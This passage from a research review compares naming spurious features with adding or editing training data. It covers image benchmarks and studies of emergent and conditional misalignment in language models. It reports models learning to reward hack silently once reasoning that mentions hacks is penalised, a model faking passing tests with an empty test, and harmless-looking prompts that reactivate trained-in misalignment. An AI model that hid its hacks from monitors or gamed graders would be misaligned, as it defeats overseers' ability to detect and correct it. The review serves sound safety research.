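| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacks and mentions it | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Hacks and doesn't mention it | 1.0 | 1.0 |
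| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With the penalty, an honest attempt scores higher than an open hack, but a silent hack scores higher than both. Training can therefore lower the penalty without making the model more honest, because the penalty applies only to the text feature the developer named, and the model can stop using that feature while still hacking.

Google also did a comparison run that hid the reasoning from the part of training that applied the penalty, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although the experiment was small. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused more hacking, because a model can learn more hacks as reinforcement learning continues, even without a penalty. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their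 reasoning. Developers can use the reasoning to detect hacks, but this works less well if they train the model not to mention them.

### Edits that change the true answer

Adding data doesn't require saying which feature is wrong, but it still requires deciding the right answer for each edited example. Alavi works out how many false accepts a linear model can tolerate before it fails on its worst group.

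Suppose the core feature agrees with the answer in a share p of the original examples, and a share δ of the edited examples are false accepts. A false accept reverses the core feature's relation to the label. In the edited data, the core feature therefore agrees with the label in a share

p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ = p − δ(2p − 1)

The model gets every group right as long as the core feature, at this reduced reliability, is still stronger than all the uncovered shortcuts together. Solving for δ gives the tolerance:

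δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

R is the sum of the uncovered shortcuts' strengths, each of which is log(r/(1 − r)) as before. The function σ turns this sum back into a share, so σ(R) is r when there is only one uncovered shortcut. With no uncovered shortcuts, R is 0 and σ(R) is 0.5.

If the core feature is right 90% of the time and one uncovered shortcut is right 85% of the time, the tolerance is (0.90 − 0.85)/0.80 = 6.25%. At that rate of bad edits, the core feature agrees with the label in exactly 85% of the edited data, so it can no longer outweigh the shortcut. The same calculation gives very different limits for other shortcuts:

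| Uncovered shortcuts | σ(R) | Tolerance for bad edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 50% |
| One, right 85% of the time | 0.85 | 6.25% |
| Two, right 85% and 60% of the time | 0.895 | 0.7% |
| One, right 95% of the time | 0.95 | None: the worst group fails anyway |

A second shortcut that is barely better than guessing lowers the tolerance for bad edits from 6.25% to less than 1%, so incomplete coverage makes a developer much more dependent on good edits. With full coverage, the model has no other feature to rely on, and it follows the core feature until half the edits are bad. The core feature then agrees with the label only half the time, which has the same effect as naming it as spurious.

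In Alavi's simulations of the linear model, the failure point was always within one percentage point of the formula. Bad edits did more harm on photographs. Alavi used the version of Waterbirds with added watermarks, and made false accepts by pasting in a bird of the other kind while keeping the old label. When the edits covered only the background, 5% bad edits reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The share of bird-swapped images that the network classified by the bird fell from 90% to 18%.

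Alavi had predicted that the network would tolerate up to 10% bad edits in this setting. The watermark was right 90% of the time, and Alavi treated the bird as almost perfectly reliable, so the formula gives 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. With both shortcuts covered, the predicted limit was 50%. Both predictions were too high because Alavi assumed equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, but only 21% of the birds were waterbirds.

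An unequal mix of classes acts much like another shortcut, since a model that always answers "landbird" is right 79% of the time. This shortcut's strength is log(0.79/0.21) = 1.32, and adding it to R lowers the tolerance to about 3% when only the background is covered and to 21% when both shortcuts are. These limits match the rates at which accuracy collapsed. With both shortcuts covered and 20% or more bad edits, the network simply answered "landbird". The match is encouraging, but Alavi made this correction after seeing the original predictions fail, so it needs a fresh test.

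The training method also affected how much harm the bad edits did. Training until the network fitted every example, including the bad edits, lowered worst-group accuracy further, to 47.2% with 5% bad edits and only the background covered. Alavi's procedure includes a *consistency term*, a penalty when the network gives different predictions for an image and its edited copy. The term helps if the edit changed only the background, but does harm if the edit replaced a duck with a woodpecker, because it then penalizes the network for distinguishing the two birds. With both shortcuts covered and 10% bad edits, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the term and 96.9% without it.

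On photographs of cats and dogs, accuracy declined gradually rather than dropping at a sharp limit. With all four added shortcuts covered, worst-group accuracy fell from 73.3% with no bad edits to 54.7% with 30% bad edits. This is probably because some animals are much easier to recognise than others. The linear formula assumes that the core feature is equally strong in every example, but in real photographs a few bad edits may be enough to make the model get the hard cases wrong while it still gets the easy ones right.

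Developers can look for bad edits by checking a random sample of those that a validator accepted. In the Waterbirds test, Alavi's procedure included the bird swap among its candidate edits, and the check rejected it because all 50 sampled edits were bad. Without this check, worst-group accuracy fell from 98.2% to 85.6%. For the background and watermark edits, the check put an upper limit of 5.8% on the share of bad edits, which is the 95% confidence limit when all 50 sampled edits are good. This limit is well below the 21% tolerance when both shortcuts are covered, but above the 3% tolerance when only the background is. Establishing a rate below 3% with the same confidence would take about 100 sampled edits with no bad ones.

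## Tests of both approaches on the same task

Most of the studies so far tested either naming unwanted features or adding training data, each with its own datasets and networks. A few tested both on the same task, comparing a gradient penalty with altered inputs, group labels with edited images, or benign training data with an inoculation prompt. The methods in each comparison also differ in other ways, so the scores need to be interpreted in light of the study's design.

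### The same marks used as a penalty or as edits

Heo and colleagues gave several methods the same masks and varied what training did with them. The gradient penalty described earlier adds this term to the ordinary loss:

λ Σₙ ‖mₙ ⊙ ∇f(xₙ)‖²

Here f is the network, mₙ is the mask for the image xₙ, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The alternative uses the mask to alter the input. With ℓ for the ordinary loss on one example and yₙ for its label, it minimises

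Σₙ [ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) + α max ℓ(f(xₙ + ε ⊙ mₙ), yₙ)]

The maximum is over all changes ε that alter no pixel by more than κ. Only irrelevant pixels change, because the mask is zero everywhere else. The network therefore has to give the right answer even under the worst of these changes to the background. Someone still has to name the irrelevant region, but training then uses altered examples with their original labels, which is a form of adding data.

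Finding the exact maximum is impractical in a deep network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations:

- *Random perturbation* averages the loss over a few random changes.
- *Adversarial search* follows the gradient to look for a change that raises the loss as much as possible, but it may miss the worst one.
- *Interval bounds* give a range that must contain the output for every allowed change. If a layer computes 3a + 2b, a is 1 and the irrelevant b can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, the output lies between 2 and 4. Repeating this for each layer gives a worst case to train on.

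The tests used four datasets: the harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy fills half the image; the sugar beet leaves; the skin lesions with coloured patches; and about 600 photographs from six ImageNet classes. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the first three. Each class is a group for digits and leaves, while the groups for skin lesions are combinations of diagnosis and patch. For the photographs, the table gives "core sensitivity", which compares how strongly the network reacts to noise on the object with how strongly it reacts to noise on irrelevant regions. Higher is better.

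| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: core sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% | 96.4% | 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% | 88.3% | 52.5 |
| Random perturbation | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% | – | – |
| Adversarial search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% | 93.8% | 58.7 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% | – | – |
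| Search and penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% | 94.6% | 65.0 |
| Bounds and penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% | – | – |

With the same marks, the two worst-case methods did better than the penalty on all three worst groups, though only slightly on the digits. Random perturbation did worse than the penalty on all three. The leaf test may favour perturbation somewhat, because the test replaces the background with a uniform colour and perturbation trains the network on changed backgrounds.

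Random perturbation can fail when there are many irrelevant features, as a small linear model shows. Suppose D irrelevant features all equal the answer in the training data, while the core feature equals the answer plus noise with variance 1/K. Random perturbation adds noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The best way to combine noisy measurements is to weight each in proportion to one over its variance, so the core feature gets a weight of K/(K + D) and each irrelevant feature gets 1/(K + D). With K = 4, the core feature's weight is 0.8 with one irrelevant feature, but only 0.04 with 96.

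The model can ignore the core feature in the second case because independent noise mostly cancels out. The average of 96 perturbed features has a noise variance of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the core feature. Averaging wouldn't help against a worst-case change, which would push all 96 features in the same direction, but such a change is hard to find in a deep network. Half an image contains hundreds of irrelevant pixels, and in the digits dataset every one of them indicates the correct label.

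A gradient penalty with λ = 1 would give exactly the same weights as the random noise in this linear model. The noise adds its variance times the sum of the squared irrelevant weights to the expected squared error, and the penalty adds λ times the same sum. A developer can raise λ to 100, which brings the core feature's weight back to about 0.81. Noise with a variance of 100 would have the same effect, but in real images it would push pixel values far outside their normal range.

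Combining the two uses of the mask nearly solved the digits task because each fails in a different way. The penalty made the network insensitive to the decoy but also to much of the digit. With interval bounds, the typical ratio of decoy gradients to digit gradients fell from 0.26 to 0.05, but the median decoy gradient was much larger, at 6.7 compared with 0.0023 under the penalty. The combined method kept both the ratio and the decoy gradients low.

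The gains from combining methods were much smaller on the other datasets, and adding the penalty to adversarial search slightly lowered the score on leaves. On skin lesions, combining search and the penalty raised accuracy on benign images without patches from 55.9% to 69.6%, but accuracy on cancers still fell from 79.6% to 70.4%. This is a better tradeoff than the penalty alone, though a clinic might not accept either. Among the worst-case methods, adversarial search needs extra gradient steps for every training image, and interval bounds work poorly in large networks.

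### Group labels against edited images

Alavi compared methods that use group labels with training on edited images. On each benchmark, all methods started from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and used the same optimiser and number of training steps. The "exact" edits repeat the process that produced the benchmark images, for instance by pasting the same bird onto a new scene. These are the worst-group accuracies:

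| Training | Waterbirds with watermarks | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 66.5% | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| Group DRO | 85.6% | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 83.1% | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 89.6% | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| Exact edits | 98.2% | 94.0% | 94.1% | – |
| Exact edits, last layer only | 95.7% | 87.7% | 89.1% | – |
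| Generated edits | 78.9% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |

Exact edits performed better wherever they were possible, with a larger advantage on the two benchmarks with two shortcuts. They also lowered average accuracy only slightly. On Waterbirds, it was 97.9% with exact edits and 98.0% with ordinary training, but 93.8% with deep feature reweighting.

The edit methods' lead on plain Waterbirds is less secure than it looks in the table. Group DRO needs strong regularization, but Alavi gave every method the same weak penalty on large weights. Just Train Twice also had a much shorter first stage than in its original tests. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, deep feature reweighting scored only about one point lower on Waterbirds than the exact edits did in Alavi's. The group-label methods did have one advantage, because Alavi used labelled validation data to choose when to stop training them or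 which settings to use, while the edit methods used the final network.

Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, so it is more informative to compare it with exact edits that do the same. In that comparison, edits did worse on Waterbirds (87.7% against 92.2%) and better on the other two datasets. Part of the advantage of exact edits on Waterbirds therefore came from retraining the whole network, and edited images aren't always better than a balanced set of real ones for retraining the last layer.

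Edits can add examples of the rare groups, whereas labels only identify the existing ones. Of the 1,113 training waterbirds, 56 are on land, and a background swap can put any of the others there. Similarly, swapping both the background and the object in any UrbanCars photograph can make both shortcuts misleading.

This only works if the edits change what they are meant to change. Alavi used an image model to repaint everything outside the main object. The edits damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases, but most of the accepted test edits didn't change the type of background. This resembles the partial editing described earlier. If only 30% of the images actually get a random new background, the background's strength in the additive model falls only from 2.94 to 1.48.

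The automatic validator missed many of these failures. In a trial with handwritten instructions on Waterbirds, it accepted 92.5% of the repainted images as showing the requested change, but only 53% of those had the intended type of background. None of the editors Alavi tried could reliably add or remove a watermark. One editor that could redraw the whole image altered the bird or car in at least 75% of cases, and the validator accepted many of those images too. Protecting the object prevented most false accepts but did not fix edits that changed too little.

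The difficulty is clearest on CelebA, where gender isn't a separate layer of the portrait and so can't be edited exactly. The validator accepted only 13–25% of the generated edits. In two of the three runs, no edits passed the checks, so the procedure returned the original network. Group DRO and deep feature reweighting, which used group labels instead of edits, both scored above 87%.

Generated edits helped more on Spawrious, the dog-breed benchmark, which also lacks exact edits. They raised worst-group accuracy from 55.1% to 73.2% when each breed had one usual location, compared with 80.1% for group DRO. When each breed had two usual locations, generated edits reached 46.5%, slightly above the best group-label method (44.1%).

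The successful edits also depend on named features. Someone had to decide that the background, the watermark or the nearby object was irrelevant and then build an operation to change it. Alavi's automatic procedure scored almost the same as the handwritten list (98.0%, 93.5% and 94.1%), but it chose from the same prepared operations. Applying edits from the library at random, including useless and harmful ones, gave only 76.3% on Waterbirds with watermarks. The table therefore compares two ways of using a named feature, either as a label on each image or as an instruction for making new images.

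Choosing the right edits mattered less in Alavi's test on text. Models learned from MultiNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and were then tested on HANS, a test set on which shortcuts such as counting shared words fail. Using all 12 available kinds of edit gave 64.7% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for the automatically selected ones and 59.0% for ordinary training. When edits take little effort and are mostly harmless, a developer may do as well by using every kind as by working out which features to name.

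### Benign data against an inoculation prompt

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested both benign data and inoculation prompts as defences against emergent misalignment. Standard tests miss conditional misalignment, which returns when a prompt resembles the training context. To look for it, the researchers asked fine-tuned models the usual eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without cues from the training data.

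In one experiment, the harmful examples were fish or seafood recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the benign ones were safe recipes without fish. After training on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, and its accuracy on a test of truthfulness didn't change. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1 behaved similarly, but it also gave misaligned answers to some ordinary questions.

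These results make sense because the poisonous recipes fit both the rule "be harmful" and the rule "be harmful when fish come up". The benign recipes contradict only the broader rule, since none of them contains fish. Safe fish recipes would have contradicted both.

The other experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary chat. The chat requests came from a public dataset, and GPT-4.1 wrote the helpful replies. The cue was a system prompt asking the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. These are the average rates of misaligned answers over the eight questions:

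| Share of insecure code in training | Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any share up to 90% | None | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| 20% | Coding format | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Coding format | 25.0% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, replacing most of the insecure code with benign chat made little difference to the rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt. A developer who asked only the ordinary questions would have thought the model was fine with either mix. Other coding contexts also raised the rate of misaligned answers. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1.

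Benign data worked much better when the model was trained on them last. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 benign chat examples. Under the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, far below 22.3%. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, so the later training didn't remove the problem completely. It's unclear how much of the difference comes from the order of training, because the experiments weren't designed to isolate it.

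To test inoculation, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt that Tan and colleagues had used. Inoculation again worked well when the test had no system prompt, but harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought the misalignment back. These prompts didn't cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained to write secure code. Unlike the trigger that Tan and colleagues found, they don't mention code.

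Another test trained models on 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual format, and when questioned in that format, the trained models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculating with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" largely prevented this in nine of ten models. However, those nine almost always called themselves Hitler when the inoculation prompt was present at test time, and often did so even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases of it had this effect, so the range of triggers depends heavily on the wording. Riché and colleagues found fewer and weaker triggers of this kind with their plain adapter than with inoculation prompts, so inoculation adapters seem less prone to the problem.

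In Anthropic's reinforcement learning, unlike in these tests, the model trains on its own answers and reasons before giving them. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two differences separately, using confidently wrong answers to trivia questions and an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers.

To test whether training a model on its own answers makes a difference, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on answers GPT-4.1 had written and another on answers from Qwen3-32B. With the inoculation prompt present at test time, 11.6% of the first copy's answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% of the second copy's. The first copy gave no misaligned answers when tested with prompts that were worded similarly to the inoculation prompt or had the opposite meaning. Training on a model's own answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1, but not with Qwen3-32B.

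To test the effect of reasoning, the researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on Qwen3-32B's answers. Under the inoculation prompt, the misalignment rate was 18.4% when Qwen had answered without reasoning, 6.3% when it had reasoned first but the researchers removed the reasoning from the training data, and 3.1% when they left it in. The reasoning may help by giving a harmless explanation for the wrong answer, such as that the user asked for one. But most of the drop occurred without the reasoning text, so something else about those answers also mattered, perhaps their format.

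These results don't show whether benign data or inoculation works better, because the experiments used different prompts to test for misalignment and trained for different lengths of time. The benign-data experiments used one pass through the data, while the inoculation experiment on insecure code used three. Dubiński and colleagues report that Kaczér and colleagues found the most effective defence during training was mixing in ordinary examples chosen to be likely under an aligned model and unlikely under a misaligned one. That comparison also included preventative steering and a KL penalty, so its result favours adding data. But it is hard to know how far to trust any such ranking without tests that include cues from the harmful data.

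### A possible explanation for conditional misalignment

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest why some learned behaviour stays tied to the training prompt. In their account, a model has a default persona, the one it shows without a system prompt, which influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes something close to the default changes the default itself, so the behaviour spreads to other prompts, whereas training under a prompt that evokes a very different persona mostly changes behaviour under that prompt.

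To test this, they fine-tuned two small models on four behaviours, including sycophancy, reward hacking and mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts. Before training, they measured each prompt's distance from the default by comparing the model's average activations on web text with and without the prompt. After training, they calculated

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

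A model that hacks 60% of the time under the training prompt and 10% under others has a narrowness of 50 points. Narrowness tended to increase with distance from the default, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance directly. They first trained a model to respond to web text under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no prompt, then taught it to reward hack under the same "playful mentor" prompt. The narrowness of the hacking fell from 18.5 points to about zero, and narrowness fell in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour they tried. These results are better evidence for a causal link than the correlation is.

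This would explain why an inoculation prompt about an evil assistant keeps misalignment out of ordinary conversation without removing it from the model. The prompt presumably evokes a persona far from the default, so most of what the model learns stays with that persona. The same account doesn't obviously explain why a prompt with the opposite meaning can bring the misalignment back.

Another of their experiments resembles mixing in benign data. They taught Qwen3-4B to reward hack under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and tried two ways of preserving its default behaviour. One was a KL penalty computed without the system prompt, and the other was extra training, also without the system prompt, on the original model's answers.

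| Method | Hacking under the training prompt | Hacking under other prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| With the penalty | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| With the original model's answers | 85.1% | 9.2% |

The penalty and the extra data both largely confined the hacking to the training prompt, where it became more common. Dubiński and colleagues found something similar when they mixed insecure code with chat. The result suggests that benign examples can teach a model when to behave badly. This explanation is still tentative for the fishing cues, because they were part of the user's question and Zhao and colleagues tested only fixed system prompts.

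The same kind of penalty worked better in reinforcement learning, where the model has to discover hacks itself. Qwen3-4B solved programming problems and could fool the grader by writing its own empty test. After standard training, it hacked in 42–55% of its answers, depending on the prompt. Inoculation reduced this to 23–45%, with large differences between runs. The penalty on changes to default behaviour reduced it to at most 0.2%, and the model still solved about as many problems as it did after standard training.

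In the test by Zhao and colleagues, a restraint that didn't name the hack worked better than an inoculation prompt that asked for it. They tested only one such prompt on one small model, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap. In the tests by Riché and colleagues, by contrast, a KL penalty performed worst, probably because the developer also wanted new habits to appear in ordinary conversation.

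### Comparisons that are missing

These studies don't measure the human effort behind each approach. Heo and colleagues call marking irrelevant regions laborious but don't record how long it takes. Alavi reports that the automatic procedure with exact edits took 20 to 31 minutes of computing time on one graphics processor, but doesn't report how much work went into the bird masks, the group labels or the editing operations. Dubiński and colleagues could generate thousands of benign replies with little human work, while finding a good inoculation prompt may only require writing one sentence or may require a long search.

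The ranking of the two approaches could easily change with the effort spent on each. Kaushik and colleagues' workers took about five minutes to rewrite a film review, so 100 hours of work would produce about 1,200 edited reviews. One person working at the speed of Neuhaus and colleagues' search of ImageNet could check 8,000 classes for spurious features in the same time. A fair test would give two teams the same number of hours, one to find and name unwanted features and the other to collect or edit examples, and then test both models on shortcuts that neither team knew about in advance.

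The image studies also did not add new natural photographs. Heo and colleagues altered pixels within marked regions, and Alavi edited features from a list, so neither tested whether varied examples can rule out shortcuts nobody has noticed, which is the main attraction of adding data. For language models, the obvious missing test is to add safe fish recipes or secure code, so that the cue no longer predicts harmful behaviour, and compare the result with inoculation on the same harmful data, using the same number of training passes and the same test prompts.
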